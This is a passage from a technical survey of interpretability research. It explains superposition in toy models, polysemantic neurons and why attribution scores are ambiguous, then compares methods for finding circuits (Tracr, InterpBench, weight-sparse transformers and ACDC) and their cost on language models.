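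## Toy models of neurons that share several features

The search problems above treat each component as either in the circuit or out of it. A polysemantic neuron's effect on the metric combines the effects of several features, and even an exact measurement does not show which feature produced it. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model to check against, so researchers study the problem in toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data with known features.

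### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of *n* numbers into a vector with only *m* dimensions and then recover the list. Each number *x*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

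*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *W*<sub>i</sub> of the matrix *W* is the direction that stands for feature *i*, and *h* is the compressed vector. Multiplying by the transpose *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points along each feature's direction. The bias *b* adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error

*L* = Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>)²

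where the importance *I*<sub>i</sub> sets how much an error on feature *i* costs.

A network with two dimensions for representing five features of varying importance stored more of them when they were sparser. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

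A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. Its error has roughly two parts:

Σ<sub>i</sub> *I*<sub>i</sub>(1 − |*W*<sub>i</sub>|²)² + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *I*<sub>j</sub>(*W*<sub>j</sub>·*W*<sub>i</sub>)²

One part of the loss shrinks as the network represents more features. The other part, interference, grows whenever two feature directions are not perpendicular. In a linear network, interference always cancels the gain from an extra feature.

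The ReLU removes some of this interference. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at strength 1, then *h* = 1 and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, both correct. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they then partly or wholly cancel.

Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active, and let the two features be equally important. Sharing the dimension then gives an average loss of *p*²/3. If the dimension is reserved for one feature and the model always guesses the average value of the other, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever *p* is below 4/7, and at *p* = 0.05 its loss is about a nineteenth as large. At that *p*, dropping the second feature is better only if its importance is less than about 3% of the first's. The arrangement with the lowest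 loss changes abruptly as *p* or the importance varies. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in trained networks and compared them to phase changes in physics.

When all features were equally important and equally sparse, they settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature had to itself:

*D*<sub>i</sub> = |*W*<sub>i</sub>|² / Σ<sub>j</sub>(*Ŵ*<sub>i</sub>·*W*<sub>j</sub>)²

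Here *Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> is *W*<sub>i</sub> rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others gets 1, and each member of an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
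| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. Later work varied the set-up. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) kept all features equally important and describes an intermediate state in which the stored features overlap but the network still drops some features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied how often each of 1,000 features occurs. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed how many features the network stored.

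The toy models represented features that tended to occur together as perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions. With two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between the groups. If language models do the same, a circuit for a narrow task may suffer less interference than the total number of features suggests, because the features active in that task would mostly overlap little with each other. This would not help with claims about every possible input.

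### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A short calculation shows why the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. Choose two directions at random in *d* dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, is typically about 1/√*d*. The probability that it exceeds *ε* in either direction is at most 2*e*<sup>−dε²/2</sup>. Among *N* random directions there are about *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than *ε* stays below one as long as

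*N* < *e*<sup>dε²/4</sup>

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If overlaps of up to 0.2 are acceptable, the formula gives about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> directions.

The network cannot use all its features at once. If *k* other features are active at full strength, their random overlaps with a given feature add up to about √(*k*/*d*). When *d* is 3,072, 100 active features produce interference of about 0.18, which a later layer might filter out, but 3,072 active features produce interference as large as the signal. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active on a fixed fraction of inputs, adding features also increases the number active at once. The number of features a network can recover then grows only in proportion to *d*, although the proportion is higher for sparser features.

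### One score for two features

An attribution score is the estimated effect of one component on the metric. Suppose a layer of two neurons holds three features at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each feature's first coordinate is the amount it adds to neuron 1, and its second is the amount it adds to neuron 2. On a prompt that contains A and B at full strength, the activations are A + B = (0.5, 0.87). Let the metric be the activation along A's direction, which equals the activation of neuron 1. Ablating this neuron to zero lowers the metric by 0.5, so the neuron's score is 0.5. This score is the sum of +1 from A and −0.5 of interference from B.

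The score alone does not determine how strongly each feature is active. A at half strength with nothing else active also gives 0.5, and so does A at 0.75 with C at 0.5. For strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, the score is *a* − (*b* + *c*)/2, which is one equation with three unknowns. Adding neuron 2's reading still leaves more than one solution, because the three directions sum to zero, so raising all three features equally changes neither neuron. A researcher who knows the directions and can assume that at most two features are active can work out the strengths. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption, but they also have to learn the directions.

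More accurate patching would not help here. The metric is linear, so a gradient gives exactly the same number as an ablation, and neuron 1 does contribute 0.5 to the metric. The mistake is to read that 0.5 as the neuron's contribution to representing A. In real models, gradients that flatten out add a separate error.

A corrupted prompt can isolate A's contribution if it changes only A. The table shows the effect of copying neuron 1's activation from different corrupted prompts into the clean run with A and B.

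| Features in the corrupted prompt | Neuron 1 in the corrupted run | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| B | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Only the first prompt gives A's true contribution of 1. With the last prompt, the neuron that carries A seems to lower the metric. Changing one word in a sentence can easily change several features at once, and without a list of features, a researcher cannot check that the neuron's other features stayed constant.

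### Circuits built from shared neurons

A researcher who keeps neuron 1 in a circuit because of feature A also keeps part of B and part of C. B gets a quarter of its strength from neuron 1 and three quarters from neuron 2 (the squares of its coordinates), so a circuit for B needs both neurons, as does a circuit for C. Because the two circuits contain the same neurons, listing those neurons does not explain how the network distinguishes B from C.

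Some evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons that activated most strongly for each class of text in several datasets. The selections for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. However, positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary and subject matter, so much of the overlap could come from features that both classes contain.

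Averaging over a dataset can also hide a neuron whose effects cancel out. Suppose a third of the prompts contain only A and the rest contain only B. Neuron 1 scores +1 on the first group and −0.5 on the second, for an average of zero. A search that discards low-scoring components would remove the neuron, even though it changes the metric on every prompt. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.67 and keeps the neuron, but would also keep neurons that contribute only interference.

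Interference also appears in the connections between features. A later neuron that reads A's direction has a weight of −0.5 from B only because the two directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They consider them a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other on a single prompt, to an account of the whole model. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so most of the spurious connections carry no signal. Anyone analyzing the weights themselves has to deal with all of these connections, and Olah and colleagues studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this.

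### Computing with shared neurons

To test whether networks can compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), each input needs two neurons if there is no sharing, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs. Every neuron was dedicated to a single feature when the inputs were active at least 30% of the time, but all the neurons were highly polysemantic when the inputs were active 0.1% of the time.

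In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The main feature causes almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations, so a researcher who labels neurons by the inputs that activate them most would miss the other features.

Some neurons served largely to cancel errors introduced by others. In one simplified example, a neuron receives inputs *a* and *b* with weights 2 and −1/2, and sends its activation to the outputs for *a* and *b* with weights 1/2 and 2. If *a* = 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it adds the correct value of 1 to the output for *a* but a spurious 4 to the output for *b*. A second neuron responds to *a* and pushes the output for *b* below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. A circuit for *b* would have to include this second neuron even though it carries no information about *b*.

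In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far such sharing can go. In their basic task, each feature is on or off, only a few are on at once, and one layer must compute whether both features in each pair are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer checks whether features A and B are both on by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features sometimes make a few of these neurons fire by mistake, but averaging over many neurons reduces the error.

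If the *m* input features are in superposition, a layer of about √*m* neurons can do this for a fixed error tolerance, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors build up across stacked layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. With these correction layers, a deep network of width *d* can emulate a logical circuit of width about *d*<sup>1.5</sup>.

They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains all the pairs in readable form. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations could therefore detect a combination of features very accurately even if the model never uses that combination. This is a reason to test features by intervention in circuit discovery.

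Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed. Suppose a layer must be able to output *m*′ features in any order, depending on its weights. Specifying one of the *m*′! possible orders takes about *m*′ log *m*′ bits. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least about √(*m*′ log *m*′). The same limit applies to computing a chosen list of pairs, and it holds even for networks that make some errors. It follows that *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features.

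This limit does not apply to the layer of Hänni and colleagues, which computes about *m*²/2 pairs with √*m* neurons, because it computes every pair and its weights do not have to specify a selection. For a chosen list of *m*′ pairs whose results stay in superposition, Adler and Shavit estimate that the same method needs about *m*′<sup>2/3</sup> neurons. Their own construction needs about √*m*′ log *m*′, which is close to the minimum.

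For 3,072 neurons, *n*²/log *n* is about a million, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower because the theorem leaves out a constant. A million is far below the 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> directions available for storage, and the number of features a layer can compute does not grow exponentially with its width. But a million is still a few hundred times the number of neurons, so a researcher who replaces polysemantic neurons with features to get interpretable units may face a much larger search.

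### Polysemanticity with neurons to spare

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemanticity can arise even when a network has more neurons than features, so superposition does not explain all of it. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from random starting weights and the course of training, not from the requirements of the task.

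Their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a network similar to the toy model above, but with an added L1 penalty on the total size of its activations. The benefit of representing a feature pushes each of its weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Large weights grow and small ones shrink until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one whose weight for that feature was largest at the start.

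With *m* neurons, two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU prevents the interference, and both features can stay. For *n* features, this predicts about *n*²/4*m* polysemantic neurons, and the experiments followed this trend. A network with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons would have about 25. To make such collisions rare, the number of neurons has to approach the square of the number of features.

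An L1 penalty on the activations removes superposition in the model of Elhage and colleagues, but the same kind of penalty helps produce polysemantic neurons in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. A fix for one cause of polysemanticity may therefore not work on the other. Lecomte and colleagues suggest splitting a shared neuron into two copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

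A commenter on the report objected that the training data never contained two features at once. He expected much less sharing if features sometimes occurred together, because sharing would then have a downside. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing. They also acknowledged that developers seldom use L1 penalties on activations in modern networks. Something else, such as the nonlinearity of the neurons, would have to tie features to single neurons in a language model.

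Bereska and Gavves list dropout as another possible cause of neurons sharing features. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, which encourages a network to store the same feature in several places. Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated features may instead be responding to one word with several meanings. For example, a neuron can respond to both senses of "bank" because the word is the same. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests this explanation on language models.

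These causes can all make an attribution score ambiguous in the same way, but they imply different numbers of features for a search to handle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that finding a neuron that responds to several things does not show which cause is responsible. To demonstrate superposition in the strict sense, researchers would have to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions.

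### From toy models to language models

Elhage and colleagues argue that their results fit observations of larger networks, where clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are presumably more specific and therefore rarer. These observations are reasonable evidence for the theory, but researchers already knew about them, and the mere existence of polysemantic neurons fits the incidental account equally well.

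The detailed results of a toy model also depend on its design. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated several of the experiments and found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping a feature look quite different with other activation functions. Hänni and colleagues assume in their constructions that features are sparse and either on or off, but they say it is unclear whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

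Even the term "feature" is hard to apply to real networks. In a toy model, the features are the inputs the researcher supplied. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues provisionally define a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and nobody can apply it without training the larger network.

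The amount of interference in a toy model depends on how many features it has, how often they are active and how much each one matters. Elhage and colleagues leave open how to estimate these quantities for a real model, and whether larger models would have more or less superposition. Toy models therefore cannot predict how much of an attribution score in a language model comes from interference.

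## Experiments on small networks with known or simplified circuits

In the toy models above, researchers chose the features and watched how training arranged them. Other experiments study circuits in similarly controlled settings. Some use networks small enough for a program to check every candidate circuit, some build a known circuit into a network and then search for it, and some train a network in a way that keeps its circuits small.

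### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests for a circuit single out one explanation. They trained an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute the XOR of its inputs A and B. Its 18 connections have 262,144 subsets. A program ran every candidate circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

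An explanation also needs a role for each neuron. For each of the 85 circuits, the program went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. This produced about 536 complete readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that hold its intermediate values. XOR can be computed as "A or B, and not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how well the neurons match the algorithm, using activation patching. Suppose certain neurons are thought to hold the value of "A or B". The program runs the network on A = 1, B = 0 and copies those neurons' activations into a run on A = 0, B = 0. In the algorithm, "A or B" is now 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the output should be 1. A perfect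 score requires the network to agree with the algorithm on all 16 pairs of inputs. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and the program found 159 ways of placing them among the neurons.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if only one explanation passes the agreed tests. In this network, the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm, and the algorithm's location were all unidentifiable.

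The totals overstate the disagreement. The 85 circuits include the whole network and others with superfluous parts, so fewer than 85 are minimal. Many readings differ only in labelling. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. In one reading a neuron computes "NAND or NOR" of the inputs, and in another it computes NAND alone, but these are always equal because NAND is 1 whenever NOR is. Other readings differ in where they put the threshold between 0 and 1. One neuron counts as a NOR gate with a threshold of 0.321 and as a NAND gate with a threshold of −0.003, because its activation has more than two levels and the method allows only two labels. The program also tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four fitted. The two shortest of these four are the same formula with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate values swapped.

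Some of the ambiguity is real, however. In the second network, two neurons could each serve as "A or B". This is the same redundancy as in the max(*a*, *b*) example, and here it arose through ordinary training. The two algorithms in the first network are also different procedures, and no choice of labels turns one into the other.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, even though the program checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one reading. But the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates a network was trained on at once rose from one to four. Language models are much larger than these networks and perform many more tasks, so the two trends give conflicting predictions for them.

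Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, a classifier trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part alone. Each of these, combined with the entire front part, is a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But these circuits differ only within a part about as small as the XOR network.

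### Whether one explanation is enough

In reply to their own result, Méloux and colleagues offer the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be useful, for example by predicting the model's behaviour or showing how to change it. Several explanations can meet that standard. Similarly, classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

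This reply works as long as the explanations lead to the same predictions about whatever the researcher wants to do. They all predict the output on normal inputs, since that was the test they passed, but they may lead to different predictions about how to remove a behaviour. In the max(*a*, *b*) network, a researcher who knew only the circuit with *a* would wrongly expect ablating *a* to stop the behaviour. To be sure that a model can no longer do something, a researcher needs all the circuits, or at least a test that would reveal the others.

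Preferring the smallest circuit does not guarantee a single explanation either, because several circuits can tie for smallest. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and justify every component it leaves out. Their experiments show that an explanation can pass the current tests without being unique. How many substantially different explanations a language model's behaviour has remains unknown, and nobody can find out by enumeration.

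### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can check whether a discovery method's answer is correct if they decide in advance how the network works. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, which has two main kinds of operation. One applies a function at each token position separately, like an MLP layer. The other selects some positions and averages their values, like an attention head.

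One of their example programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. On the input "x a c x" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph that leads from the tokens and their positions to the output.
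2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are fixed.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention block, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It reserves separate, perpendicular directions in the residual stream for each variable and connects the blocks.
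6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled model for the example has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. One MLP layer and one attention head perform the entire computation, so a correct method should return only those two components.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, and no two variables share a direction. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The example model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The original represented each token's target position by switching on one of several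 dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to use a single number. Even this limited training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method. Passing them is only weak evidence that a method will work on superposed features, which these models do not have.

### Training a network around a known circuit

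In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) sought realism by training transformers from scratch with an objective that forced a known circuit into them. Their collection has 86 small networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The method first assigns each step of the known circuit to particular heads or MLP layers of the new network. During training, it repeatedly picks a step, copies that step's value from one input into a run on another, and does the same with the assigned components in the network. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. Earlier researchers developed this technique, called interchange intervention training. It never intervenes on the unassigned components, so they can perform part of the computation undetected. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, components outside the intended circuit often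 affected the output.

To close the loophole, they also copied activations into *unassigned* components during training and penalised the network if its output changed from the correct answer. Training continued until the network passed both kinds of test on all the validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

The finished networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. They also resemble those networks more closely than compiled models do in how ACDC's pruning affects their accuracy. However, components outside the planted circuit can still affect the output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these components' activations with averages, one component at a time, there was almost no effect. When they used zeros instead, some components mattered a lot, and in one network zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75%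 of the outputs. This may be the usual problem with zero ablation, because the second penalty still allows an outside component to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. A method that reports such a component would score lower on this benchmark, although the network does need the component in one sense.

Planted circuits are still useful because a circuit published for a trained model may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues measured how often patching each component of GPT-2 small changed the model's answer on 10,000 IOI sentences. Some heads outside the published circuit had larger effects than some heads inside it, so if a search method disagrees with that circuit, either could be wrong.

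### How well search methods found the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of their Tracr-based networks. ACDC tests each edge by intervention. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and a variant learns which edges to keep. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect from a gradient, and a variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several intermediate points.

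Each method's score, computed across all its settings, is the probability that it ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC did significantly better than both versions of subnetwork probing and much better than plain edge attribution patching. About 74% of the time, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from the version of subnetwork probing that selects components. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on manually found circuits, had shown no clear difference between these two methods.

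The integrated-gradients variant was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. On one network, every other method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

The ranking may depend on how these networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the interventions worked perfectly. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. The benchmark also defines the true circuit by copying activations between inputs, which is essentially how ACDC tests edges.

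The benchmark is closer to an easy case than to the worst-case analysis Gupta and colleagues describe, because each network runs a single algorithm and has too few features for superposition. They argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits here will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That does not quite follow even for an easy case, since a method might fail here because of the unusual gradients and still work on ordinary models. The results are better evidence about why methods fail than about which one to use on a language model.

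### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They did not choose the circuits in advance, but this sparsity makes it harder for a network to spread one concept over many neurons or use one neuron for many concepts.

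After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The permitted number of nonzero weights starts high and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also keeps only the largest quarter of activations at each point and sets the rest to zero.

Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each component is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single dimension that a layer reads from or writes to, and each edge is one nonzero weight. An adjustable number for each component determines whether it stays on or is fixed at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to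 reduce both task error and circuit size. This pruning needed a lot of tuning, with 256 runs for each combination of model and task, and the researchers still had to remove leftover components from some circuits by hand.

At equal loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Some of this difference may arise because the main measure of size is the number of edges, and in a dense model nearly every pair of neighbouring components has one. More direct evidence for the circuits is that their few components were enough to do the task, and that ablating these components while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

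This pruning method also found much smaller circuits than selecting the components with the highest gradient-based attribution scores, at every level of accuracy. On InterpBench, by contrast, learned selection was no better than the best attribution method. The first study measured circuit size and the second measured agreement with a known circuit, but a method's success on one kind of small network does not carry over to every other kind.

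The researchers worked out three circuits in detail, spending about a day on each. They had picked tasks that looked simple.

| Task | Components in the explanation | Connections to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Closing a flat or nested list | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation |
| Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |

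In the string circuit, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

The list circuit allowed a stronger test. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the nesting. The unpruned model failed this way, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list as if it were nested. Correct predictions about inputs outside the original task are much better evidence for a circuit than a good score on the task itself. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists,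 but this is only weak evidence that they use the same averaging mechanism.

These circuits are not completely faithful. Gao and colleagues froze the excluded components at their averages. In early tests, the circuits held up much less well when those components were given values from other inputs instead. They also tried patching between pairs of prompts, which gave better scores but worse circuits. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. More complex tasks still involved some polysemantic components.

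A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights, because a weight that makes sense in one circuit may do something different in another. It tested weights in the sparse coding model of Gao and colleagues, in a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, a dense language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, while most weights in dense models cannot. The result for nonzero weights is the one that matters, because the paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which alone would give a score of 99.9% in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero.

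### The price of sparsity

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this gap but not remove it. GPUs get most of their speed from hardware units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, which sparse models generally can't use because their nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with these units and about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and that it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way.

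If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. So far, Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Even then, they expect circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large, because the components are so small.

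The sparse models show that a transformer can perform some simple tasks with circuits a person can follow. The sparse training may have created these circuits, however, so a dense model may not contain them. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model. At each layer, small networks called bridges convert the activations of one model into those of the other, and mixed runs, partly sparse and partly dense, are trained to give the same output as the dense model.

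The researchers then changed one component in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. Altering the component for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that a direction found through the sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps. Establishing that would require matching the whole circuit and testing its intermediate stages. Gao and colleagues suggest applying bridges to a narrow range of important behaviours in a large model, such as deception or refusal, so that researchers need not translate everything the model does.

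## Search algorithms and what they cost on language models

Researchers usually want to find circuits in an existing language model rather than one they trained to be sparse. The search algorithms used on existing models examine only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits. None of them guarantees finding the smallest circuit, as expected from the hardness proofs.

The basic unit of compute is a forward pass on one prompt. Some methods also need backward passes, which compute the gradient of the metric, the rate at which the metric changes with each activation. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

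### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the manual procedure of starting at the output and working backwards. The user supplies a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold *τ*. The program compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. As Conmy and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works like this:

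1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Let the circuit *H* be the whole network *G*, and list its components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first component on the list and go through the edges that lead into it, starting with those from the latest layers.
4. Remove one edge temporarily by replacing the sender's contribution to this component's input with its value from the corrupted run. Edges removed earlier stay removed.
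5. Run the clean prompts and measure how much the KL divergence has risen. If it has risen by less than *τ*, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Repeat for the remaining edges and then for the remaining components.

The removal test in step 5 is

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*G* ‖ *H* without the edge) − *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*G* ‖ *H*) < *τ*

The search tests each edge once, so it needs at most one forward pass per edge for each prompt. A head has three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. A model with *N* heads has about *N*²/2 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so it has about 3*N*²/2 edges between heads. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this gives 31,104 edges, close to the full count of 32,923 that includes the MLP layers, the input and the output.

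Quadratic growth is much slower than exponential growth but still requires a lot of computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC, running on one Nvidia H100 GPU, took 5.2 hours to search GPT-2 small with 200 IOI sentences and 11.3 hours with 400. The shorter search took about 0.57 seconds per edge. At that speed, searching the roughly 3.87 million edges of CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter coding model, would take 26 days. Each pass through the larger model also needs about 100 times as much computation, which raises the estimate to more than seven years on one GPU. Extra GPUs can split up the prompts in each test, but they cannot simply split up the edges, because each result depends on which edges the program has already removed.

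ACDC's best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task. GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any continuation is valid. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, using a threshold of 0.01585 and the difference in probability between valid and invalid years as the metric. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, but Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of it. Some of the other 194 edges may be superfluous, since the earlier researchers had not tested every edge separately.

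### How the order and the threshold change the answer

In the max(*a*, *b*) network, ACDC removes whichever component it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output, and ACDC found only one of them.

The order also mattered on a trained model. ACDC normally goes through the heads in a layer from the highest-numbered to the lowest. The numbers are arbitrary labels, but on one task, continuing repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by going from the lowest to the highest.

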